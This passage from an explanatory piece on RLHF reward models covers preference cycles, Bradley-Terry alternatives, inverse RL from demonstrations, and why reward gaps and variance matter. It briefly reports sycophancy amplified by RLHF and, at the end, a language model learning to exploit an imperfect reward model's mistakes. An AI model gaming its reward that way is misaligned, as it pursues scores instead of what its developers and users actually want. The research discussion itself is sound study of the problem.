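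A cycle in raters' preferences can even hide the direction of their bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four answers, a and b of one type and c and d of another. Raters prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent and c to b 64 per cent. By the paper's measure, which averages the log-odds of choosing the first type over the second, raters favour the first type. But the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives that type the lower average reward. The example is artificial, but it shows that an auditor can't always infer the raters' bias from the reward model.

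Some newer models relax the assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) learns a probability distribution over each answer's quality, and Bradley-Terry is a special case of it. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robot videos, processes both videos together to predict a preference. In a test on unfamiliar videos, this raised its ranking score from 0.325 with Bradley-Terry to 0.655. A model that only compares pairs could represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), but it would then have no single reward for a robot to maximise.

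Other researchers have returned to demonstrations, the expert-written answers that developers usually train a language model to copy before they collect any comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how to treat this step as IRL. A reward model learns to distinguish the experts' answers from the language model's own, while the language model learns to produce answers that score as well as the experts'. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used a small set of features so that people could read the resulting reward. That reward improved models both when used to select among finished answers and when used to guide further training. Learning from demonstrations avoids assumptions about how raters err, but it requires an assumption about how experts write, because anything they do out of habit will also earn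 a reward.

### Is the ranking enough?

The size of the gaps between rewards and the shape of the noise don't matter when a developer needs only the right order of answers. This is the case in *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for this. A wrong β then does no harm, though temptation or hidden context can still put the answers in the wrong order.

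A ranking isn't enough when an improvement on one question comes at the expense of another. Whitfill and Slocum describe a model that corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 to the developer, and a rival with slightly better style on two other questions, worth 0.2 each. The rival wins two comparisons out of three. They prove that no method can always choose the better model from such wins and losses. Researchers usually estimate the size of each gap from how often people choose one answer over the other, but nearly everyone would prefer both the correct medical advice and an answer without a spelling mistake, so these frequencies would be similar even though the gaps are very different. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair.

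Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for the better answer, which took 6 to 10 per cent longer than simple comparisons. The amounts clustered more tightly than the logistic distribution that they take the Bradley-Terry model to imply. In a test with pairs of models that differed on only three questions, training on the amounts selected the model people preferred 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for training on comparisons. However, the payments were hypothetical, and a dollar may not mean the same to everyone, although the researchers adjusted for how widely each person's amounts varied.

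Risk causes a similar problem. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. Everyone ranks winning above the certain 0 and the certain 0 above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, so a learner who knows only the ranking of outcomes can't tell whether to take it. Noisy comparisons can reveal how far apart the outcomes are in value, as Hanna's occasional soups did, provided the noise model is right.

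RLHF also depends on the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce, however well it ranks them. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales with the variance of those scores to the power −⅓, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger.

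In their experiments, they used another reward model in place of human preferences. They compressed its scores without changing the ranking, which reduced the variance to 0.11, and trained a language model on the compressed scores. The language model improved more slowly than it did under a reward model that had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66 per cent of the language model's answer pairs correctly. Early in training, some imperfect reward models worked better than the original, uncompressed scores. With longer training, though, improvement under imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the language model learned to exploit their mistakes.
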